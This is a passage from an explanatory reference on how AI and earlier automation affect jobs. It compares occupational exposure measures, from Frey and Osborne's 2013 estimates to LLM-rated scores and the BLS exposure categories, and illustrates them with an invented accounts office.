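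To test this, they compared the US government's job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and identified the tasks each occupation had lost and gained. They rated the expertise a task needs by how rare and specialised the words in its description are. Across 303 occupations, pay rose and employment fell where tasks had become more expert, and the reverse happened where tasks had become less expert. The clerks who fared differently after 1980 are examples of both patterns.

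| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

(These figures come from the census, which counts fewer bookkeeping clerks than the 1.6 million in the official employment statistics.) Computers automated basic bookkeeping, which left accounting clerks with more problem-solving. They also automated the more expert record-keeping that inventory clerks did, which left those clerks with counting, stocking and weighing. Autor has described a similar contrast in other occupations, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*. The number of proofreaders fell and their pay rose once software checked spelling. The number of taxi drivers rose by 249% between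 2000 and 2020, while their wages stagnated.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the decline in accounting clerks. Computers may have let each clerk do so much more bookkeeping that firms needed fewer clerks. Under either explanation, the occupation survived four decades of computers but employed half a million fewer people by the end.

In the invented accounts office, AI takes over the easy bookkeeping, which should raise the skill the job needs. But it also drafts reports, one of the more demanding tasks, while the clerks still open the mail. The office could therefore end up with one or two expert jobs and one simple one.

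Freund and Mann add the rule that when a machine takes over a task, workers increase the time they spend on all their other tasks in proportion. A clerk with a typical week spends six hours on disputes and two on paper. If AI did everything else and needed no checking, she would spend thirty hours on disputes and ten on paper. In Freund and Mann's simulation, average pay in the most exposed occupations also rises, largely because the mix of workers changes.

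The rule assumes that there is enough of the remaining work. Ten clerks with thirty hours a week each for disputes would have 300 hours, but the office has only 60 hours of disputes a week, a fifth of what it would need to keep everyone busy. Freund and Mann hold prices fixed to isolate the effect of changing tasks, so in their model the occupation can sell whatever it produces at the same price, which an accounts department can't do.

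### Six clerks, or twelve

The 2.8-clerk estimate assumed that checking takes a tenth of the time the four automated tasks used to take. If the checker often has to trace errors back through several steps, half is a more cautious guess.

- Exceptions, disputes and paper: 80 hours, as before
- Checking the four automated tasks: 160 hours
- Total: 240 hours, or 60% of the original 400

That is six clerks. AI does four tasks that filled 80% of the week, and the office saves 40% of its hours.

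Suppose processing becomes so much cheaper that the volume of work doubles. The office then needs 480 hours, or twelve clerks, two more than it had before AI. Volume would have to rise by two thirds to keep the original ten. If checking is as quick as in the earlier estimate, a doubling would support only 5.6 clerks, and volume would have to reach about 3.6 times its original level to keep ten.

Growth on this scale depends on who is buying. In a firm's own accounts department, the number of invoices depends on how much the firm buys, and it won't buy more just because invoices are cheaper to code. The department might still find new work, such as producing reports weekly instead of monthly, or chasing debts that were previously too small to bother with. A company that keeps books for small businesses has more room to grow. If it passed on the whole saving, its labour charge would fall by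 40%, and it would need that cut to bring in twice the work. One company could do this by taking customers from its rivals, but they couldn't all do so at once. Total employment would grow only if many people who now do their own books, or keep none, started paying for the service.

Gans considers the same problem in Amodei's remark about the last 10% of a job. Lawyers might do better work for more clients, or there might be less work and fewer lawyers. If AI did 90% of the work and lawyers spent no more time on the rest of each case, a law firm would need ten times as many cases to keep all its lawyers busy.

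### How firms can get round a bottleneck

Supporters of task-by-task automation can reply that these objections assume the old process stays in place, when a firm can change it to suit the machine. The accounts office could require suppliers to send electronic invoices in a fixed format with a valid order number, and reject invoices that don't comply. That would prevent many of the exceptions that AI or a clerk would otherwise have to resolve.

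Demirer and colleagues find that such changes may come suddenly. In one of their examples, with an easy step and a hard one, the firm uses no AI until AI can get the easy step right half the time. Between 50% and about 92%, AI does only the easy step. Above that, the firm has AI do both steps in sequence, and each further improvement saves more than before. An office that has changed little for years may therefore be close to a large change.

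Firms can also regroup the leftover tasks. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, found signs of this on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Job postings that involve AI ask for slightly more tasks than others, and more often combine tasks that clients rarely requested together before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets are about 52% higher than those of comparable postings. This shows that clients can regroup tasks quickly, though writing a new posting is easier than changing employees' duties.

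Regrouping tasks can protect a job but still hurt some of the people doing it. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), a strong bundle of tasks can protect a senior job while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. In the accounts office, senior clerks might take on all the checking as well as the disputes, and the firm might stop hiring juniors.

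The simplest response is to accept more mistakes where they cost little. Under the cost rule for a single task, a check is worth making only if the errors it catches cost more than the checker's time. If the AI charges a $15 box of pens to the wrong department, the office loses little. If half the checking time in the six-clerk estimate goes to items like this and the office stops checking them, it needs 160 hours, or four clerks. But it still has to know which items are safe to leave unchecked, and a small invoice from a fraudulent supplier looks much like any other.

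### Operators, travel agents, tellers and typists

Links between a job and the rest of a company's work can delay automation for decades without saving the job, as happened with telephone operators. Operators once made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, the American telephone company. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began automating only in the late 1910s and took decades more to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay to the links between switching calls and nearly everything else the company did, because it had built a complex production system around the operators. The new equipment was also profitable at first only in larger markets.

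Online booking displaced travel agents much faster. Their employment is now more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom, according to figures Garicano cites in Silicon Continent. The remaining agents plan complicated trips and charge for it. As with the accounting clerks, the job became better for the smaller number of people who still do it. Average weekly pay at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

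Bank tellers are the usual example of a job that survived automation. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers per branch in the United States fell by more than a third while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%, according to figures quoted in a Hacker News thread that colinprince started. Two thirds as many tellers in 1.4 times as many branches is 93% of the original number, so the new branches almost offset the cuts at each branch. Banks opened more branches partly because each one became cheaper, and partly because deregulation allowed it.

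Dutt writes in *How to AI?* that total teller employment rose for a quarter of a century after cash machines arrived, but that mobile banking later helped erode branch banking. Cash machines took over one of a teller's tasks and customers still came to the branch for the others, whereas mobile banking gave them fewer reasons to visit. Growth in demand protected tellers' jobs only while banks kept the branch-based process in which they worked.

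Typists lost their work in yet another way. Someone still had to type the letters, but word processors made typing and correcting easy enough for managers to do themselves, so the task moved into managers' jobs. An accounts office could lose tasks this way too, if AI can correctly code a receipt that a manager photographs, because the manager could then enter the expense without a clerk.

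## How studies score tasks and occupations for exposure

Researchers who score exposure ask what a machine could do with the work as it is currently done. They set aside most of the complications described so far, such as how hard it is to separate a job's tasks and how much more bookkeeping customers would buy at a lower price. Since 2013 they have rated whole occupations, workers' abilities, the wording of patents and individual tasks, and they have reached very different conclusions about who is most exposed.

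### Whole occupations

Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) estimated that 47% of American jobs are at high risk of automation. The two Oxford researchers wanted a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations, but they and a group of machine-learning specialists judged only the 70 they felt surest about. They read the O*NET description of each and asked whether up-to-date computer-controlled equipment could do the work, given enough data. They scored an occupation 1 if they thought a machine could do all its tasks, and 0 otherwise.

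To extend these labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne used nine O*NET ratings of job features they expected to limit automation. Three concern physical work (manual dexterity, finger dexterity and cramped workspaces), two concern creativity (originality and knowledge of the fine arts), and four concern dealing with people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). A statistical classifier estimated how the ratings related to the labels and gave every occupation a probability of automation. Frey and Osborne called occupations above 0.7 high risk. Those occupations employed 47% of American workers, and medium-risk occupations employed another 19%.

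Office jobs scored near the top, with data entry keyers at 0.99, bookkeeping clerks at 0.98, payroll clerks at 0.97 and general office clerks at 0.96. Bookkeeping clerks were not among the 70 labelled occupations, so nobody had judged whether a machine could code an invoice or reconcile an account. Their 0.98 means only that their nine ratings resembled those of occupations the researchers had labelled automatable.

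Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half the labels and predicting the other half, repeating this 100 times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled safe, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels follow a consistent pattern, but the test can't show whether the labels were right.

People have often read the figure as a forecast. Osborne and Frey replied in *Automation and the future of work* (2018) that they had estimated only what was technically possible, not how quickly it would happen. But their original paper said that high-risk occupations were potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", and that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline. Thirteen years after that paper, the United States still employs 1.6 million bookkeeping clerks.

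The assumptions about creativity and social skill have held up less well. Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians as an example of workers whom creative intelligence would protect, and they noted that chat programs still couldn't pass for people even in plain text. According to *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a comparison of such measures by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, experts of that period underestimated what generative AI would do. Writing, analysis and reasoning get high exposure scores in newer measures. Ten years after the original study, in the Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets*, Frey still expected the 2013 bottlenecks to hold automation back unless there were major breakthroughs.

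### Workers with the same job title

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) argued that machines take over tasks, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. They estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, compared with Frey and Osborne's estimate of 47%.

Arntz and colleagues used Frey and Osborne's probabilities for occupations to estimate a risk score for each worker. Their data came from an international survey in which adults reported what they did at work, such as selling, exchanging information or working with their hands. The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each American respondent started with several possible probabilities. The researchers ran a regression (a statistical estimate of how one quantity varies with others) to predict the probability from the respondent's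 tasks and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to whichever possible probability was closest to the prediction, and repeated the procedure until the weights settled. They extended the scores to 20 other countries. The share of workers scoring 70% or more ranged from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

Arntz and colleagues gave bookkeeping clerks as one of two examples. Only 24% of these clerks in the US could do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact, so Arntz and colleagues thought a score of 98% for the whole occupation must be too high. That is a fair point about replacing the entire job, but contact with people is not always a separate obstacle. If a clerk asks a colleague in person who ordered a printer, software that finds the order number removes the need for the conversation.

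Osborne and Frey disputed the method. The regression included sex, education and income as well as tasks, so an accountant with a higher salary was rated safer from automation. They also doubted that two truck drivers' tasks differ enough to matter, and argued that firms simplify work to suit a new machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, but nearly all of them in the developed world ended up using the tractor.

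The 70% cut-off also explains part of the gap. Predictions from a regression generally vary less than the figures behind them, so fewer workers get extreme scores. Arntz and colleagues found this, with scores moving from both ends towards the middle. A worker at 68% doesn't count as high risk, although the estimate hardly differs from that of a worker at 71%. Osborne and Frey cite a later OECD study, which left out the demographic variables, that put 14% of jobs above 70% and another 32% between 50% and 70%. Counting every job that was more likely than not to be automatable would have given 46%.

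*Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) found in a like-for-like comparison that accounting for the variety of tasks within occupations lowered the share of American jobs at high risk from 38% to 9%. By this estimate, about a quarter of the original 38-point gap, between 47% and 9%, was not due to that variety. The later estimates also rely on the 70 labels from 2013. If those labels were wrong about which abilities machines lack, better data on workers' tasks could not correct them.

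### Abilities and patents

The computer scientist Edward Felten and the management scholars Manav Raj and Robert Seamans began with areas of AI such as image recognition and language modelling. According to the ILO, experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, assessed progress in these areas. Paid online workers then rated how closely each area relates to the abilities that O*NET lists, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. An occupation's score adds up these ratings, with more weight for the abilities that matter most in the job. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries scored near the top, and dancers near the bottom.

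This measure could pick up language models early, because language modelling was one of the areas it covered. Its weakness is that a system can have an ability a job requires without being able to do the job. Reconciling accounts and chairing a tribunal both require reading comprehension, but a system that reads well may be able to do only one of them.

Michael Webb, an economist then at Stanford, compared the wording of patents with the wording of tasks. He identified AI patents by searching for terms such as "neural network", extracted verb-noun pairs from their titles, and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task statements. If many AI patents were about classifying documents, for example, an occupation that involves classifying documents would score higher. The method doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what AI will be able to do. But firms never use many of the inventions they patent,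 and much of the important work on language models was never patented. The method also misses tasks that patents describe in different words.

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) report in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* that both measures predicted which employers would advertise AI jobs and how the skills those employers asked for would change. The measures were less useful for estimating exposure to language models. Eloundou and colleagues compared their own scores with earlier ones and found a modest positive link with Webb's AI measure, but almost none with Felten's after accounting for pay and the other measures.

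### Could a language model halve the time?

Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks directly. They asked raters to imagine a worker of average expertise with access to OpenAI's best language model and the software that people in the job already use, and to judge whether the model could at least halve the time the task takes with no loss of quality. Equal quality meant that the recipient of the work would not notice or care that a language model had helped. The imagined model could take in about 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year unless the worker supplied it.

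Each task went into one of four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Examples in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No exposure: the model saves less than half the time or lowers quality | Repairing equipment; work that needs a lot of contact in person |
| E1 | Direct exposure: a chat window is enough to halve the time | Translating; summarising a medium-length document; writing code |
| E2 | Halving the time would need extra software built around the model | Searching a firm's own records; handling long documents |
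| E3 | Halving the time would need the ability to handle images | Reading text from PDFs; scanning images |

They merged E2 and E3 in their analysis, and this reference calls the combined category tool-dependent exposure. They acknowledged that the threshold of half was somewhat arbitrary, and said they chose a high one because they expected real savings to fall short of the raters' estimates.

The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had previously reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. They knew the technology well but came from few of the occupations they were judging. They mostly rated O*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are general descriptions that several occupations share, and often didn't know whose work they were rating. This can lead to wrong ratings, because "execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both casino cashiers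 handing over banknotes and online merchants sending e-mails. GPT-4, the strongest OpenAI model at the time, rated all 19,265 combinations of task and occupation.

People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed in 81% of cases, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each put only about 15% of tasks in that class. The correlation between their ratings of direct exposure was a weak 0.22, compared with 0.65 for whether a task had any exposure, direct or tool-dependent. So the raters agreed fairly well on which tasks a language model could ever help with, but much less on which it could already help with unaided.

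Eloundou and colleagues turned the classes into three summary measures named after Greek letters. All three count direct exposure fully and differ only in how much weight they give to tool-dependent tasks.

| Measure | Credit for a tool-dependent task | Average occupation score (people / GPT-4) | Workers with over half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | None | 0.14 / 0.14 | 3% |
| Beta | Half | 0.30 / 0.34 | 19% |
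| Zeta | Full | 0.46 / 0.55 | 49% |

The middle measure produced the best-known results, that about 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected and 19% at least half. "Half their tasks" is loose wording, because an occupation also scores a half if every task needs extra software and none is directly exposed. In the later published version, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 1.8% of jobs could have over half their tasks affected by a language model with a simple interface, rising to just over 46% once developers had built software around the model.

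In the human ratings, occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree averaged 0.47 on the middle measure, compared with 0.20 for those that require a high-school diploma and 0.10 for those with no formal requirement. Occupations that rely on writing and programming scored high, and those that rely on science and critical thinking scored lower. But some clerical jobs were among the most exposed. GPT-4 rated correspondence clerks at 95% even for direct exposure. On the most generous measure, it rated accountants and auditors at 100%, along with legal secretaries and administrative assistants.

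Mouchel and colleagues note that economists were still using these 2023 scores to study employment in 2026. They base their own rubric on a current system that can browse the web and use office software through the worker's account. A task that needed special software in 2023 may now need only access to the web and that account.

### Scoring the accounts office

Most later researchers turn task ratings into an occupation's score in much the same way:

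occupation score = sum, over all its tasks, of (time share × task score)

A task scores 1 for direct exposure, 0.5 for exposure that depends on additional tools, and 0 otherwise. O*NET doesn't record the share of time workers spend on each task, so Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, while Mouchel and colleagues use Bouquet and Sheffi's estimates of those shares.

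In the invented accounts office, a clerk can paste notes into a chat window and get back a draft report or letter, so reports and correspondence are directly exposed. Coding invoices and reconciling accounts are tool-dependent, because the model has to read scanned documents and access the ledger and bank records.

| Task | Time share | Task score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering and coding invoices | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
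| Reconciling accounts | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Drafting reports | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Routine correspondence | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Exceptions and disputes | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Handling paper | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.55 |

The office would score 0.30 if tool-dependent tasks received no credit and 0.80 if they received full credit. On the usual half-credit scale, it would also score 0.80 if its ledger software had a built-in language model, because the raters would then classify the invoices and reconciliations as directly exposed.

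A rater might question some of the ratings, such as the zero for exceptions and disputes, because the rubric's examples class negotiating a contract as tool-dependent. Each side could write down its position and have a language model propose a settlement, if both agreed to this. With half credit for disputes, the office would score about 0.63.

The score of 0.55 gives half credit to tool-dependent tasks, as a compromise between counting and ignoring them, so it isn't the share of work AI can do or the share of hours it would save. The hours saved depend on whether the ledger connections exist. If they do, and AI exactly halves the time for all four exposed tasks, the office saves 160 of its 400 hours a week, or 40%. If they don't, only the reports and letters get faster, and the office saves 60 hours, or 15%.

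### Surveys, capability gaps and a comparison

Henseke and colleagues built their British index from a national survey in which workers rated how important up to 44 activities were in their own jobs, from writing short documents to carrying heavy objects. Commercial language models then estimated how exposed each activity was in each of 25 broad occupational groups, a total of 1,100 combinations. The models divided their probability among four exposure classes instead of choosing one, because an activity as general as "solving problems" includes some parts that AI could speed up and others that it couldn't. The final score weights each activity by the importance the worker gave it, so two people with the same job title can have different scores.

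Henseke and colleagues also changed the threshold, counting an activity as exposed if a language model saves at least a quarter of the time beyond what existing tools already save. By this standard, 94% of British jobs had at least some exposure in 2023–24, with a fifth or more of their activities affected. Only 13% scored above a half, and no job was fully exposed. Workers who scored one standard deviation higher on the index were 12 percentage points more likely to say they used AI at work, and the older measures did not significantly improve that prediction.

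The most exposed British jobs were mainly in high-skilled scientific and technical professions, and clerks were not at the very top. One reason may be that the measure compares language models with existing tools. If accounting software already matches most payments to invoices, a language model can save less time. Another may be how general the survey's activities are. A clerk's invoice coding falls under headings such as reading forms and basic arithmetic, which also cover a good deal of a chemist's day.

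*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, again compares AI with entire occupations. It describes what AI can do and what each occupation requires in nine cognitive, social and physical domains, then calculates the gap between them. A small gap means high exposure. For current systems, the gap is smallest in routine information processing and administrative work, and largest in occupations that require contextual judgement, understanding of other people, complex decisions and responsibility.

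Clerical work is at the top of the OECD ranking and professional work is at the top of the British one, probably because the two measure different things. The British ranking adds up the activities AI can help with, so lawyers score high because they spend much of the week reading and drafting, which a language model can speed up. The OECD ranking measures the gap between what a job requires and what AI can do. Lawyers also have to decide what advice to give and answer for it, which widens that gap however quickly the drafting gets done. Administrative jobs make fewer demands of this kind. The capability gap is therefore the better guide to which jobs AI might take over entirely, while the sum of activities is more useful for identifying whose work it might speed up.

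The ILO compared the older measures by putting each on a scale from 0 to 1. It also calculated each measure's correlation with wages. A positive correlation means that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed.

| Measure | Correlation with wages | Office and administrative support |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 | Among the two most exposed groups |
| Webb | 0.27 | Raised, but below business, computing and engineering |
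| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 0.54 | Notable, but below business, computing and education |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.42 | Notable, but below business, computing and education |

The ILO also averaged these and three other measures. Business, financial and computing occupations scored highest, and the average had a correlation of 0.30 with wages. The average is hard to interpret because it combines the probability that machines can do a whole job with the share of tasks that a language model could speed up. The ILO warns that putting the measures on a common scale doesn't make them interchangeable.

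Office and administrative support is also hard to rank because the official classification puts bookkeepers in the same group as postal carriers, couriers and meter readers, who lower the group's average exposure. This matters most for measures of exposure to language models. The ILO found that exposure varied more within lower-skilled groups, including office support, than within professional ones.

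All these methods rate tasks that exist now, so they can miss jobs that disappear because the work is no longer needed. The ILO gives the example of typewriter mechanics. Nobody built a machine to align typewriter keys or repair ribbon mechanisms, so a rater would have seen little exposure, but the job disappeared because offices stopped using typewriters. AI can also affect workers through neighbouring occupations, whatever their own jobs' exposure scores. If firms need fewer paralegals and accountants, some of those workers will apply for jobs in compliance or office administration and compete with the people already there.

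### Why professional jobs moved up

Dishwashers scored 0.77 on Frey and Osborne's measure and short-order cooks 0.94, but both are among the 34 occupations in which Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks. Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians as an example of a safe occupation in 2013, but in GPT-4's ratings ten years later they were 100% exposed.

Manual jobs rank lower in the newer exposure scores mainly because those scores assess a different technology. Frey and Osborne included mobile robots, which they expected to drive trucks and work in kitchens, while the newer scores cover language models, which can't do physical work. The newer scores therefore don't measure whether a robot could wash dishes.

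Professional jobs rose in exposure rankings partly because AI improved at writing and analysis, and partly because researchers no longer assumed that it couldn't do such work. In Frey and Osborne's 2013 study, a high rating for originality or persuasion generally went with a lower probability of automation, and better-paid jobs tend to rate high on both. The criterion also became broader. Frey and Osborne gave an occupation a 1 only if a machine could do all of it, while Eloundou and colleagues counted any task that a person could do in half the time with a language model's help. A job full of reading and writing can therefore score high on exposure even if a machine couldn't do the whole job.

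The measured exposure of clerical work has changed much less, because the rules and records that made bookkeeping look automatable in 2013 also make it easy to describe to a language model. However, much of a clerk's exposure requires additional software, so a clerk's score depends more than a translator's on how much weight researchers give to software that firms have not yet installed.

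## How much the scores depend on the way they are built

An exposure score depends on several choices, including the weight given to software that firms have not yet installed. To find out how much these choices matter, Mouchel and colleagues built several versions of the same index. Seven open-weight language models rated every pair of occupation and task in O*NET, using the time-halving test and four classes from the 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, whose GPT-4 ratings served as the benchmark.

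### Seven raters, four versions

Mouchel and colleagues varied the evidence given to each model. In half the versions, the model received only descriptions of the occupation and the task. In the other half, it also received up to five passages from a collection of about 53,500 news articles and research abstracts, along with survey answers about the occupation, such as how often its workers talk face to face. It then had to split the task into two to five steps and base its rating on the steps that take most of the time.

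They also varied how they combined the seven ratings. A simple average counts every model equally. The calibrated versions give each model a weight, chosen so that the weighted average is as close as possible to a measure of what people use Claude for. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one.

| Version | Average task score | US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
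| 2023 benchmark | 0.35 | 36.2 million |
| No extra evidence, simple average | 0.47 | 69.0 million |
| No extra evidence, calibrated | 0.38 | 49.9 million |
| Extra evidence, simple average | 0.31 | 39.0 million |
| Extra evidence, calibrated | 0.26 | 30.1 million |

The same seven models, rating the same tasks by the same definitions, put anywhere from 30 to 69 million Americans in highly exposed occupations.

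The extra evidence lowered the scores, but it's hard to tell which part did so, because the passages, the survey answers and the step-by-step procedure were always used together. The passages also come largely from business and technology outlets, which report more on AI in offices than on building sites, so a low score for physical work may only reflect a lack of coverage.

Calibration lowers the scores partly because the target was zero for every task with no recorded Claude use. Only 7.6% of the tasks had any, and the target averaged 0.067 across all tasks. Qwen3 had the lowest average score of the seven models, 0.205, and no weighted average of the models can have a lower mean. The fit therefore gave Qwen3 51% of the weight and two other models none.

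The target also reflects who uses Claude. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) kept an employment study fixed and changed only the AI platform whose records supplied the exposure scores. The estimated effect changed by a factor of 1.9, and scores from one company's consumer and business channels gave effects of opposite sign. Mouchel and colleagues recommend their uncalibrated version for describing what AI can do rather than who has adopted it.

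### Credit for software that does not exist yet

In the benchmark, 41.4% of tasks are in the classes that require extra software or the ability to handle images. With the extra evidence, each of the seven new raters put only 12% to 24% of tasks in those classes. Six of them rated more tasks as directly exposed than the benchmark's 13.5%, so they weren't stricter in general.

Of the tasks rated tool-dependent in the benchmark, 41% stayed in that middle category in the calibrated index, 41% dropped to no exposure and 18% rose to direct exposure. For example, presenting cases to judges and juries, a task for lawyers, and negotiating bargaining agreements dropped to no exposure, while reading court pleadings and gathering data on competitors rose to direct exposure.

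Half credit for the middle class of tasks is only a convention, so Mouchel and colleagues recalculated their results with other weights. The table gives the number of American workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Weight on tool- and vision-dependent tasks | 2023 benchmark | Extra evidence, simple average | Extra evidence, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
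| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The calibrated index counts more exposed workers than the benchmark with no credit for missing software, but fewer with half credit. Judging whether the 2023 scores were too high therefore requires choosing a weight first. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no evidence about AI can settle that choice, because the weight depends on what the index is for.

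The 0.5 cut-off makes the differences look larger, as the 70% cut-off did in earlier studies. When the weight rises from 0 to 1, the benchmark's count rises more than thirteenfold, while the average worker's exposure rises less than fourfold, from 0.15 to 0.56.

The accounts office's score depends on both the rubric and the weight given to the middle class. If the clerks' ledger and bank records both open in a browser, the 2026 definitions make reconciling accounts directly exposed, while coding scanned invoices still depends on image handling. The office then scores 0.65 instead of 0.55 at half credit for the middle class, and 0.50 instead of 0.30 with no credit. With full credit it scores 0.80 under either set of definitions. The range is narrower under the newer definitions because fewer of the hours are in the middle class.

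### The occupations that moved

The calibrated index still ranks occupations much as the benchmark does, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the changes for some occupations are very large.

| Occupation | 2023 benchmark | Calibrated index |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General pediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |

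The occupations that fell most involve physical work or live interaction, and those that rose most involve documents and analysis. The low score for court reporters is debatable, because they turn speech into text, which software also does, and the rubric lets the worker use a microphone. The score makes sense only if court reporters are limited by their time in the courtroom, not by the work of producing the transcript.

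Office and administrative support had one of the largest falls in exposure among the 22 major occupational groups, along with healthcare practitioners and protective services. Only legal occupations and business and financial operations rose. Office support probably fell so much because it includes many tasks done at a counter or on the telephone. Tasks that involve explaining, announcing or reporting things to people often dropped from direct exposure to none, because a chatbot can draft the words but can't shorten the conversation.

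One office task that dropped to zero was telephone operators' work of watching switchboard lights and connecting calls. The rating follows the rubric because a chatbot would not help an operator do this faster, but automatic switching took over most of this work long ago.

The changes also affect who would get help from a programme for exposed workers. Moving from the benchmark to the calibrated index lowers the share of the lowest-paid fifth of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 4.7% to 0.5%. In the highest-paid fifth, the share rises from 34.2% to 38.4%.

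### Changing only the rater

Exposure scores depend on which language model applies the rubric. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models apply the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues to the same tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement was as low as 57%. In their analysis of employment by county, changing the model turned a significant negative effect into an insignificant positive one.

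Some of the difference between scores comes from one rater being more generous than another. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3,666 tasks an average of 8.6 points higher than the smaller Claude Haiku did, and the gap was about the same across the whole scale. A constant gap doesn't change how the tasks rank. But for a single task, the gap could be about 35 points above or below that average, and the correlation between the two models' scores was 0.76.

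The evidence on rankings is mixed. Yin and colleagues said the rankings from their three models "barely correlate with each other", according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. The results in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) are more reassuring. Models from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai rated how well AI could learn each task by reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. The models' average scores differed, but the broad relationship with older exposure measures held whichever model did the rating.

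Instructions outside the rubric also affect scores. In a test described in *The Delegation Divide* (2026), Claude's average task rating rose from 1.33 under a neutral instruction to 1.64 under its software's default instruction, which tells it that it is a coding agent with tools. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), removing the scoring guide entirely left 83.5% of scores within 0.1 of their original value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores seem to come from assumptions about AI's abilities already built into the models, with the rubric only adjusting them.

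### The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined five scores to avoid relying on any single one. It sorted 831 occupations into four categories of relative exposure: low, moderate, high and very high. BLS describes the method in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*.

Three of the sources are theoretical: the ability-based measure by Felten, Raj and Seamans; the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues; and a measure by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang, who had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the Eloundou framework. The other two use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do.

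BLS combined them in four steps:

1. Within each source, it gave every occupation a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score.
2. Where a source did not cover an occupation, it predicted the rank from the other sources and the occupational group. It did this for 211 of the 4,155 ranks.
3. It took the median of the three theoretical ranks and, separately, the median of the two usage ranks.
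4. A clustering algorithm, which groups items with similar values, sorted the occupations into the four categories by these two medians.

Suppose an occupation has theoretical ranks of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60, and usage ranks of 0.80 and 0.50. Its median theoretical rank is 0.75 and its median usage rank is 0.65, and it is grouped with other occupations that have similar pairs of medians.

Ranking occupations removes the effect of generous or strict raters, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. But ranks don't show how much of each job AI can do. If AI became able to do twice as much of every job, no occupation would change category. BLS warns that "very high" means high relative to other occupations, not in absolute terms.

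The five sources are not fully independent. Eisfeldt and colleagues used the Eloundou framework, and Anthropic's measure counts Claude use only for tasks rated as exposed under that framework. Three of the five depend on the same 2023 rubric, including two of the three used to calculate the theoretical median. Yu adds that the Eloundou and Felten measures both draw on O*NET, so their agreement isn't fully independent either.

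BLS also notes that the theoretical sources are based on AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier. It adds that all five sources treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks, abilities or activities, which leaves out bottleneck tasks and the links between steps. It also says the categories don't separate automation from augmentation and don't forecast jobs, wages, productivity or adoption.

TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, fall into the "very high" category. They include customer service representatives, whose employment BLS expects to fall 5% by 2035, and web developers, whose employment it expects to grow nearly 4%. BLS makes those projections separately. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that BLS assumes technology will progress roughly as it has in the past.

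### Adding physical work, regulation and liability

Firms may be unable or unwilling to use AI for a task it can do. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga try to separate these obstacles in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (2026), a George Washington University working paper. They split O*NET's tasks into 23,850 smaller units and had three language models rate each one on three scales, each from 0 to 4. Where the models disagreed, each read the others' reasoning and rated the unit again.

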